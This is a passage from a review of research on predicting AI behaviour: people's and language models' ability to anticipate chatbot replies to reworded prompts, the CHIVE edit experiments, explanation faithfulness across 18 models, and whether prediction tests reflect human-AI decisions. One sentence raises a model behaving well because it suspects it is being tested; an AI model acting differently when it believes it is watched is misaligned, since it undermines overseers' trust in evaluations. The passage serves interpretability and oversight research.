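Karny and colleagues calculated the scores from the model's internal activity just before each reply, not from the chatbot's text. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, while its internal score averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error. It could equally mean that the internal score is a poor guide to how the replies come across, since they validated it against system prompts written to produce different levels of each trait, not against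 people's impressions of the replies. *Neural Transparency*, an earlier study by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), has the same ambiguity. Its participants wrote their own system prompts and misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, again compared with internal activity. To find out whether people can predict what a chatbot will write, a tester would need other readers to rate the replies.

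## Predicting what a reworded prompt will change

A tester can also show Anna how the bank's chatbot usually replies to the man who earns 52,000, owes 30,000 and wants a loan. The tester then rewords his message and asks her whether and how the reply will change. This is counterfactual simulation with a prompt as the input. The chatbot's replies vary, so a "change" has to mean a change in how often it does something, such as turning the man down.

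Some edits add or remove a fact, for instance by leaving out the debts or saying that the man has just lost his job. Like the edits to the loan application, these test which facts Anna thinks the chatbot takes into account. Other edits change only how the request is worded or laid out. The tester can write "obtain" for "get", mention the debts before the income, put the figures in a list or add "please". Anna's predictions for these edits show whether she thinks the reply depends on anything besides what the man is asking. If she thinks of the chatbot as a clerk who reads the message and applies the bank's policy, she should predict that "please" makes no difference.

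The distinction between the two is not sharp. A man who mentions his debts first may seem more worried about them, and even a clerk might respond to that. The tester can ask other people whether two versions of a message mean the same thing and drop the pairs they disagree about.

The test also needs edits that don't change the reply. If every edit changes it, a person who always answers "it will change" gets full marks. Participants would soon work out that every edit they are asked about matters, even one as small as adding or removing "please".

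### When an effect is only noise

Suppose the chatbot turns the man down in 6 of 30 runs with his original wording, and in 15 of 30 when his debts come first. The difference is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.117

The 95 per cent interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.117, or about 0.07 to 0.53. The order probably matters, but the effect could be small or large. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take about 630 runs of each version.

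A tester who tries many edits will also mistake some chance differences for effects of the wording. If the chatbot turns the man down 35 per cent of the time whatever the wording, the rates in two batches of 30 runs will still differ by at least 30 percentage points about 2 per cent of the time, and by more than 15 points about 22 per cent of the time.

Suppose the tester tries 100 edits, of which ten raise the rate from 20 to 50 per cent and 90 do nothing. On average, five or six of the ten will show a rise of at least 30 points, and about two of the 90 will show a difference that large. So roughly a quarter of the apparent effects are noise, and Anna loses marks when she correctly predicts no change for those edits. Retesting the edits that appeared to have an effect, using fresh replies, would remove nearly all of these false effects.

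### Searching for edits that matter

Most small changes to a prompt probably do nothing interesting, so testers have to search for the ones that do. *Would this change your answer?* automates the search with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). The researchers ran each target system 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the replies and flagged behaviour that seemed unexpected and occurred in at least 30 per cent of them. It then tried roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause, and the target system produced 30 new replies to each edited version. A second language model counted how often the behaviour occurred, using the same yes/no question throughout.

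In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's output usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The table shows the effect of three edits to that prompt, and of edits to two prompts for Qwen3-8B.

| Behaviour | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma misstates the function's range | "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 87% | 3% |
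| The same | "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 87% | 57% |
| The same | A comment explains what the two inputs do | 87% | 73% |
| Qwen picks *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows | The show moves from first place to last | 100% | 13% |
| Qwen portrays Woodrow Wilson as seeking peace, though the user calls him a fascist dictator | A fictional name replaces Wilson's | 97% | 10% |

Renaming the inputs doesn't change what the program does, so anyone who believes that Gemma works out the range from the arithmetic would predict no change in its replies. They would also expect the explanatory comment to help a lot. The comment's real effect is uncertain, because the fall from 26 to 22 of 30 replies has a 95 per cent interval from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise. With the list of shows, Qwen's written reason for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* was the show's fame, so someone who had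 read it would have had no reason to expect the order of the list to matter.

These effects are very large, but they don't show how sensitive chatbots are to wording in general, because CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour and then for edits that stop it. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, calls it a common observation that even slight rephrasing may change the output. The effects look smaller in studies that didn't select for surprising behaviour. Ratings differed only slightly when Vasilyev put presidential actions in a new order each day, and most answers stayed the same when Hase and Potts added cues to multiple-choice questions, though such cues do more than reword the question.

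### Turning the edits into a test

The researchers turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. The false claims were plausible because they came from edits that Opus had selected as worth trying.

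The gap between the two cut-offs makes it very unlikely that an edit with no effect will be counted among the true claims. With 30 replies to each version, such an edit would produce a 50-point difference less than twice in 10,000 attempts. The false claims are more prone to error. An edit that really raises the rate from 20 to 50 per cent has about a one in ten chance of showing a change of 15 points or less, and so being counted as having "no effect".

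The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and edits whose effect did not recur when a language model redid them from a description. This left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma. The filters make the test fairer but less like ordinary use, where causes can be vague and an effect may depend on the exact words.

The predictors were language models, not people. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original prompt, the reply and a description of the edit, then gave the probability that the claim was true. It was correct on 73 per cent of the edits that mattered and 74 per cent of those that didn't. The main measure reported is AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Opus 4.8 scored 0.814, GPT-5.5 0.819 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.793.

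The researchers then gave the predictors explanations from three tools that read Gemma's internal activity. One answers questions about the activity, another describes it in sentences, and the third lists the concepts that seem to be active. None of the tools improved the predictions. Opus 4.8 scored between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, and Gemini's score fell to 0.654 with the tool that writes sentences.

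One failure shows how a true description can mislead. A user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers on the video site Twitch set. The user named no channel, but Gemma looked up one called "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function. Opus 4.8 first gave a 56 per cent chance that changing the default would change Gemma's behaviour. After the tool described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, Opus lowered its estimate to 32 per cent. Changing the default stopped the behaviour.

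*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the same work, points out that the test suits methods that look only at inputs and outputs, because every cause it covers is a part of the prompt that someone can edit. Tools that look inside the system might do better on questions that editing the prompt can't easily settle, such as whether a system behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

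### Training a model to predict its own changes

The researchers also trained models to answer "yes" or "no" to the claims about their own behaviour, using about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They then tested both models on a task that wasn't in the training. Each model had judged a personal dispute after the user gave an opinion on who was at fault, and had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. For each model, the verdict would have changed in 150 cases and stayed the same in 150. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

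| Predictor | "Yes" when the opinion mattered | "Yes" when it didn't | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 86.5% |
| Opus 4.8, predicting Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 55.5% |
| Opus 4.8, predicting Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 64.5% |

The untrained models' results show why a test needs both changes that affect the output and changes that don't. If the test had included only opinions that mattered, the small model would have scored 100 per cent and the large one zero, although neither could tell which opinions mattered. Training helped the small model a great deal with opinions but less with hints added to multiple-choice questions, where it still answered "yes" for 53 per cent of the hints that made no difference.

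On new claims from CHIVE, the trained models predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. To test whether the models were using private knowledge of themselves, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own. The models had apparently learned patterns in the target system's behavior, which anyone could learn from enough examples.

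The training data are noisier than the test data, because the researchers used only ten replies per prompt. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit does nothing, two batches of ten will differ by 50 points or more about 4 per cent of the time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE's method to train a model to state how likely a behaviour is after an edit, and rewards it with a Brier score. This avoids sorting edits into those that matter and those that don't.

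### What people expect of rewording

Most research on people has observed them writing prompts. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise try and fail to design prompts for language models. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people seeking help with software, reports that some participants didn't seem to recognise that their wording affected the quality of the output. One thought the assistant worked the same way as a search engine.

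Someone who holds that belief should expect "loan income 52,000 debt 30,000" to work as well as a full question, and "please" to do nothing, and a tester could check whether they predict this. But the quality of a person's prompts is weak evidence of what they believe, because they may know that wording matters without knowing which wording to use, or may reach a good prompt by trial and error. Some participants in the software study found it faster to keep revising their own prompts than to follow the guidelines they were given.

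Hong and Roth's experiment comes closest to a direct test, since people predicted how GPT-4 would answer edited questions. But an edit such as changing "all birds" to "some birds" changes what the question asks. Few studies seem to have tested whether people can predict the effect of a rewording that keeps the meaning.

A sound study would use equal numbers of edits that keep the meaning and edits that change a fact. Within each kind, half would change the reply and half would not. If Anna thinks of the chatbot as a clerk, she will expect the reply to change when a fact changes and to stay the same otherwise, so she would get every item right in two of the four groups and every item wrong in the other two.

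Participants should predict a rate rather than only say whether the reply will change. In the example with the debts first, the tester could tell Anna that the chatbot turned the man down in 6 of 30 runs before the edit, and ask how often it will do so afterwards. If she says 12 of 30, her squared error against the measured rate is (0.40 − 0.50)², or 0.01. Repeating the original rate would give an error of 0.09. Anna's error is close to the smallest she could expect. Because 30 runs give only an estimate of the true rate, even someone who knew it was 50 per cent would have an average squared error of about 0.008.

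The tester would also need a second set of edits, drawn at random from the ways people rephrase their messages, because edits chosen for being surprising will make almost anyone look ignorant. The random set would show how often rewording matters in ordinary use, and whether people overestimate or underestimate this.

Finally, some participants should predict how a human clerk would respond to the same edits. If their predictions match other participants' predictions for the chatbot, people are probably assuming it responds as a person would. Showing another group examples of the chatbot's replies to other reworded messages would test whether people can learn its patterns, as Llama did with Qwen's.

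## Language models in place of human predictors

Hase and Bansal trained 32 students in person and collected 2,166 predictions. Mayne and colleagues used language models in place of people and collected about 400,000 pairs of predictions for one of their analyses. These stand-in predictors cost little per answer and don't get tired. They can also make each prediction without any memory of earlier ones, so practice can't inflate their scores in a second round.

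The bank could replace Anna in the same way, by giving a language model the ten past decisions with written rationales and asking it to predict 20 new ones. If the rationales raise the model's score from 12 to 15, they contain information that this model can use. Anna might gain less if she forgets or misreads the rationales. She might also gain more if they correct a mistake that the model doesn't make. For example, a rationale about debts could correct her belief that only income matters, but would add nothing for a model that already predicts that banks will refuse people with heavy debts.

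### From trained predictors to prompts

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Bansal and two colleagues used T5, a small language model, as the predictor. They trained it on the target system's outputs and had it predict each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. They then calculated T5's gain (its accuracy with both minus its accuracy with the input alone) separately for explanations that gave away the output on their own (leaking) and those that didn't:

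adjusted score = (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items) ÷ 2

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak, and they raise T5's correct predictions on those items from 54 to 81. The other ten rationales lower its correct predictions from 5 to 4. Overall accuracy rises by 0.26, but the adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes in accuracy, (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 2, or 0.10.

If 90 of 100 explanations leak, the other ten count as much as those 90 combined, which makes the score noisy. The non-leaking group also includes explanations that point to the wrong output. One question asked when people buy more products, and the system answered "economic boom". The human-written explanation was "being able to use", the text of a different option. It made both T5 and a human predictor change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

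The researchers checked T5 against people by making predictions themselves and by asking online workers to rate explanations. Neither check shows how well ordinary users would have predicted the system's outputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes another way to prevent leakage. A second model, the student, learns to imitate the target system and gets explanations during training but not during the test. Explanations from people helped students imitate the system. Among the automatic methods, attention helped most; it shows how strongly a network draws on each word. But a student learns by adjusting its internal settings over many examples, which is very different from reading ten rationales.

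Later studies prompt a language model to make the predictions, much as they would instruct a human participant. The 2023 benchmark ALMANACS covers several types of explanation and task. In ConSim, which Poché, Jacovi and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model reads 20 texts with a classifier's outputs, then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 others. Some prompts include concept explanations, which list themes the classifier has learned and the outputs each theme favours. ConSim's ranking of methods for finding these themes was consistent across datasets, classifiers and predictors.

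### Explanations from 18 language models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models as target systems, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets contained profiles of people, and the system had to judge, for instance, whether an employee would soon leave or a patient had heart disease. The seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. For each profile, the researchers picked another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Editing the profile instead could have created an implausible person, such as an executive on a very low salary.

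With the dilemmas, there were 7,000 pairs. Five language models predicted each system's answer to the second item in a pair, once knowing only its answer to the first item and once after also reading its explanation of that answer. The table gives percentages. A false change is a prediction that the system will switch its answer when it keeps the same one.

| Predictor | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
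|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 38.8 | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 35.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 29.9 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

Explanations from all 18 systems helped the predictors, raising their average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points depending on the system, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. But the two best predictors gained less than half as many points as the other three, so the benefit depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and nobody knows how much a human reader would gain.

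Mayne and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the explanations are faithful, meaning they reflect how the system reaches its answers. They argue that a faithful explanation should reveal the system's criteria and so help a predictor anticipate its answers to similar questions. An unfaithful explanation could help too, for example by supplying medical facts the predictor lacked. To test for this, they replaced each explanation with one from a system in a different family that had given the same answer.

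For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that one employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, and Sonnet's stressed her low salary and entry-level job. When a second profile gave her a longer time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors predicted each system's second answer correctly when they had that system's explanation and incorrectly when they had the other's.

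On average, though, borrowed explanations did nearly as well. For the top three systems in each family, they provided around nine-tenths of the benefit, with normalised gains of 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for a system's own explanations.

The remaining advantage was statistically significant in every family. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to self-knowledge that no outside observer has. Their comparison can't establish this, because the other systems were explaining their own answers and had no record of the target system's behaviour. An observer who had studied that record might have explained the system as well as it explained itself. In the CHIVE experiments, models trained on each other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as their own.

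The drop in false changes raises another doubt. If the systems kept their answers in 70 per cent of pairs, the drop would add 12.9 points to Qwen3-32B's accuracy. Its total gain was only 11.9 points, so explanations would have made it slightly worse at recognising real changes. Mayne and colleagues don't report how a predictor would have scored by always repeating the original answer.

They also count how often all five predictors were wrong after reading an explanation, which happened in 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the system. They call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictions may have been wrong without them too. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car crash into a barrier, killing the four men inside, rather than swerve into four women crossing the road. Its explanation was that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the sexes were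 swapped, it swerved into the men.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Mayne and colleagues used one answer per input, but the noise ceilings they estimated for two systems were more than double the measured gains, so unstable answers explain less than half of the shortfall. The objection matters more for single cases, since GPT-5.2's reversal could have been due to chance.

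### Predicting a classifier by doing its job

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the ConSim experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Four language models predicted the outputs of six text classifiers, which had tasks such as sorting biographies by occupation or film reviews by sentiment. The language models were given concept explanations, word weights, written rationales or no explanation. The classifiers had misclassified half of the chosen texts, so always predicting the true label would score 0.5.

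In one version, the predictors got a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no examples or explanations. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Poché and colleagues conclude that the predictors were largely doing the classification task themselves.

But a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored only 0.5, so one that scores 0.7 must also match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. These predictors had no information about the classifier, so presumably the same texts misled both, or some of the supposedly correct labels were doubtful. The predictors were giving their own answers, a strategy that balancing the items by correctness doesn't prevent. On the IMDB film reviews, by contrast, they gave the correct label more than 90 per cent of the time and matched the classifier only about half the time.

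Examples and explanations changed the predictions little. Any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction on 77 to 90 per cent of items. For three of the predictors, concept explanations typically raised scores by one to three points, but written rationales didn't reliably help. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation.

The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Qwen-3.5-9B scored 0.712 on average with either explanation. Instructing it to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered its scores.

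Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains from explanations with labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a predictor can't rely as much on what it already knows. They don't claim that the predictors ignored the explanations.

One version of ConSim is meant to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested it with an explanation that only linked each label to its class, such as Class_0 to "surgeon", without describing how the classifier decides. This explanation changed the average score by only 0.002 when the class names were visible. When they were hidden, it scored 0.022 above the best real method and 0.138 above no explanation. Banning the class names from explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a phrase like "performs operations" would also identify the surgeons.

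Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the target system's errors and adding, as a baseline, an explanation that only reveals the labels. They also recommend using several predictors, preferably strong ones, repeating the test often enough to report effect sizes and significance, and choosing new or difficult tasks that a predictor can't easily solve from prior knowledge. Their own predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so the results may not hold for larger models.

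### How far the criticism reaches

Mayne and colleagues' predictors had less to gain from finding the correct answers. On the six datasets with correct answers, the target systems averaged between 39 and 68 per cent correct, so a predictor who always gave the correct answer would have matched them only that often. The answers had their ordinary names, so hidden labels weren't a problem either. The explanations also made more difference than those in Poché and colleagues' experiments.

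The criticism still applies in another form. Four of the five predictors were also target systems, so their own judgements may often have matched those they were predicting. This agreement can't produce a gain if it is the same in both rounds, but an explanation could increase it by moving a predictor's own judgement closer to what language models commonly conclude. That would fit the success of the borrowed explanations. Mayne and colleagues told predictors to simulate an analyst who might disagree with them, but a similar instruction didn't help Qwen-3.5-9B.

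The test would be stricter with equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers. Mayne and colleagues balanced the correct labels in their sets of similar profiles, but this doesn't ensure that the systems' answers changed half the time.

### Quoted evidence and written reasoning

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared language models' written explanations of their own answers with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages didn't answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the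 model's answer, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| System's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| System's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

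Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of the benefit came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 to predictions of the other two systems' answers. In one case, GPT-5-mini first predicted that a system would give 1890 as the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". After reading the system's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the system would give no answer.

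The reworded evidence was more fluent than the quoted sentence but much less useful to GPT-5-mini. People might find the fluent version easier to use. Hong and Roth leave open how closely their results match what people would do.

### Do stand-ins predict as people do?

In Hong and Roth's earlier experiment with edited questions, people and language models made the same prediction on only about 60 per cent of the items they shared. This is weak agreement for yes/no questions, because a person who is right on 63 per cent of them and a language model that is right on 80 per cent would agree on 58 per cent even if their mistakes were unrelated.

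Explanations also raised the models' accuracy much more than people's, so a researcher who tested only the models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

Limpijankit and colleagues found better agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and students, but the model and the students were checking whether finished texts contained certain points, not predicting what a system would write.

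Language models used in place of human predictors often agree with one another. Three of Poché and colleagues' predictors gave the same answer about 85 per cent of the time, and Mayne and colleagues' five predictors ranked the 18 systems similarly. This agreement makes a result less likely to depend on one unusual predictor. But language models may share knowledge and habits that people lack, so their agreement isn't evidence that people would predict the same way.

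If a language model standing in for a person predicts better with an explanation, the explanation helped at least one reader, though the help may have come from facts about the subject or from revealed labels. The improvement doesn't show how much users would gain, or whether the explanation would make them overconfident, as seems to have happened with Hong and Roth's volunteers. If the stand-in doesn't improve, the explanation may still help a person who knows less.

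The bank could still use a stand-in to narrow down 20 styles of rationale. It could then test customers with the three styles that helped the stand-in most and two that didn't help it. If only the first three improved the customers' predictions, the bank would have some reason to trust the stand-in's ranking of similar rationales for the same classifier. It would still need the customers' own scores to know how much the rationales helped them.

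## Whether prediction scores carry over to decisions made with the AI

Suppose Anna becomes a loan officer at the bank. She sees the classifier's recommendation for each application, then makes the final decision herself. She does well if she follows the recommendation when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Researchers often use prediction tests to judge whether an explanation would help someone in her position. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that researchers who do this implicitly assume that results from prediction tests carry over to decisions people make with an AI's help.

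People who predict an AI's outputs well may not make better decisions with it, because they can already see the output when they decide and need to judge whether it is right. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 applicants. Anna could have predicted all 100 outputs but can't tell which are wrong, so she follows every recommendation and makes 80 correct decisions. Ben predicts the outputs poorly, but he has noticed that the classifier does badly with seasonal workers, getting 12 out of 20 wrong. If he overrules it for all 20 and follows it for everyone else, he is right about 12 seasonal workers and 72 other applicants, or 84 in total.

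*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's decision boundary, which separates inputs by the output the system gives, from its error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Anna knows the decision boundary, and Ben knows part of the error boundary.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both prediction and reliance. Their participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with the help of a pricing formula. One version of the formula used two features:

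price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used six more features but gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment in the experiment. All participants saw each apartment's eight features and the formula's prices, but only some saw the formula's weights.

The first experiment had 1,250 online workers in five groups of about 250, one of which had no formula. The other groups studied ten apartments, each shown with the formula's price and the real one. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed the formula's price, saw it, and estimated the real price themselves. The first ten of these were ordinary. The last had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the two-feature formula priced it at $1,516,000. Anyone who can do the formula's arithmetic can predict that price without realizing that a third bathroom adds little value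 to a tiny apartment.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature formula predicted its outputs significantly better than the other groups. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature formula with its weights hidden. Participants would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the formula's price. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights of either formula corrected its inflated price less than people who saw neither formula's weights.

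Three more experiments varied the design. The table compares people who saw the weights with people who did not.

| Participants | Design | Followed the formula more closely on ordinary apartments? | Corrected the inflated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | No | Less with visible weights |
| 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | No | Less with visible weights |
| 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the formula | No | No significant difference |
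| 800 | No guess at the formula's output; some participants warned about unusual apartments | Not the question here | Less with visible weights, unless warned |

The third experiment also used a better measure of reliance. A person's estimate may be close to the formula's price because they followed it, or because they would have said the same anyway. Weight of advice separates the two:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |formula's price − first estimate|

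Someone who raises their estimate from $900,000 to $1,000,000 after seeing a price of $1,200,000 has a weight of advice of one third, because they moved a third of the way to that price. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one.

Seeing the weights, rather than predicting the system well, seems to have made people worse at catching its errors. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights predicted worst, and they were also among the groups that corrected the inflated price least. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The last experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the combination removed the significant difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't.

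The prediction task itself may have contributed to the difference. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess at the formula's output when they gave their own estimate. People without the weights wrongly expected the formula to allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low. These low guesses may have helped them by pulling their final estimates towards a more sensible price. This can't be the whole explanation, since the difference reappeared in the last experiment, where nobody had to guess the output.

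### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Buçinca and colleagues gave the two tasks to different people. Everyone saw photographs of 24 plates of food. In the prediction task, 183 participants said whether an AI would judge that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the plate's nutrients. In the decision task, 102 participants judged for themselves whether fat made up that percentage, and most of them could see the AI's recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on six plates.

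Participants who got explanations saw two kinds, each for 12 plates. One kind showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake, such as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, or apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
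|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

Trust and preference reversed between the tasks, while the two kinds of explanation tied on prediction accuracy. Prediction scores alone therefore gave no reason to choose between them, although explanations that showed similar plates made people significantly better at overruling bad recommendations. People who made decisions also preferred the version that left them more exposed to the AI's errors, so ratings were as poor a guide here as in Hase and Bansal's prediction test.

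The tie is weak evidence against prediction tests in general. Participants in the prediction task could see each plate's true fat content, so predicting the correct answer every time would have scored 75 per cent, more than the average participant did. A test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs might have shown a difference between the two explanations. The difference in decisions also rests on only three wrong recommendations per participant for each explanation, though Buçinca and colleagues report that nearly identical repeats of both experiments gave the same main results.

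Explanations improved decisions. Participants were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its recommendations alone, and 74 per cent with explanations as well. But they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention and effort. People who have to predict an AI's output must study its explanation because they have little else to go on, whereas people judging a plate of food can ignore the explanation and may do so if reading it takes a lot of effort. Participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people in the decision task avoided that effort by accepting the AI's recommendation.

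A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. But they were mostly graduate students, so they may have differed from the online workers in other ways.

### Learning where an AI fails

In a game designed by Bansal and colleagues, players have no reason to predict the AI's outputs. Objects move along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to call each one defective. Players can't judge the objects themselves, because the game decides at random which kinds are defective. They can accept Marvin's recommendation, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting makes money on average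 only if Marvin is more than 80 per cent likely to be right (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16), so players have to learn where it fails.

One player had a version of Marvin that was wrong about all small circles. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to overrule it on those too, made one more mistake on a red one, and after about 45 rounds was overruling it on small circles of any colour.

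Players earned more when a single description, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also generally earned less when the objects had more features. Each version had 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

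The consistency of Marvin's errors also affected players' choices. When Marvin erred on 70, 85 or 100 per cent of the objects that fitted a description and never on any others, players' choices improved steadily. When it erred on 85 per cent of those objects and 15 per cent of the rest, the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50 per cent.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. In the last version, accepting Marvin's recommendation on an object outside the description earns only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A player would also have to tell that Marvin was right 85 per cent of the time and not 80, the break-even rate. That is hard because the standard error of the observed rate is still about five points after 50 such objects. Refusing a recommendation therefore doesn't mean that a player expects it to be wrong. Someone who thinks Marvin is 75 per cent likely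 to be right should still refuse, because accepting would lose 1 cent on average.

### Writing assistants and translations

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) found that understanding a writing assistant better didn't lead to better decisions when using it. The 48 participants read a description of either what the assistant did or how it worked, then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. Those who had read how it worked understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. People can't judge whether a sentence is grammatical from knowing how the assistant produced it, and that knowledge may make them less inclined to check.

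Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, inferred users' expectations from their decisions. Users answered questions about foreign-language speech, and could accept a machine translation or ask for a professional one. They became better at telling when the machine was likely to be wrong, especially if they knew some of the language, and transcripts helped. They relied mainly on surface signs of error, which presumably would not reveal a fluent mistranslation.

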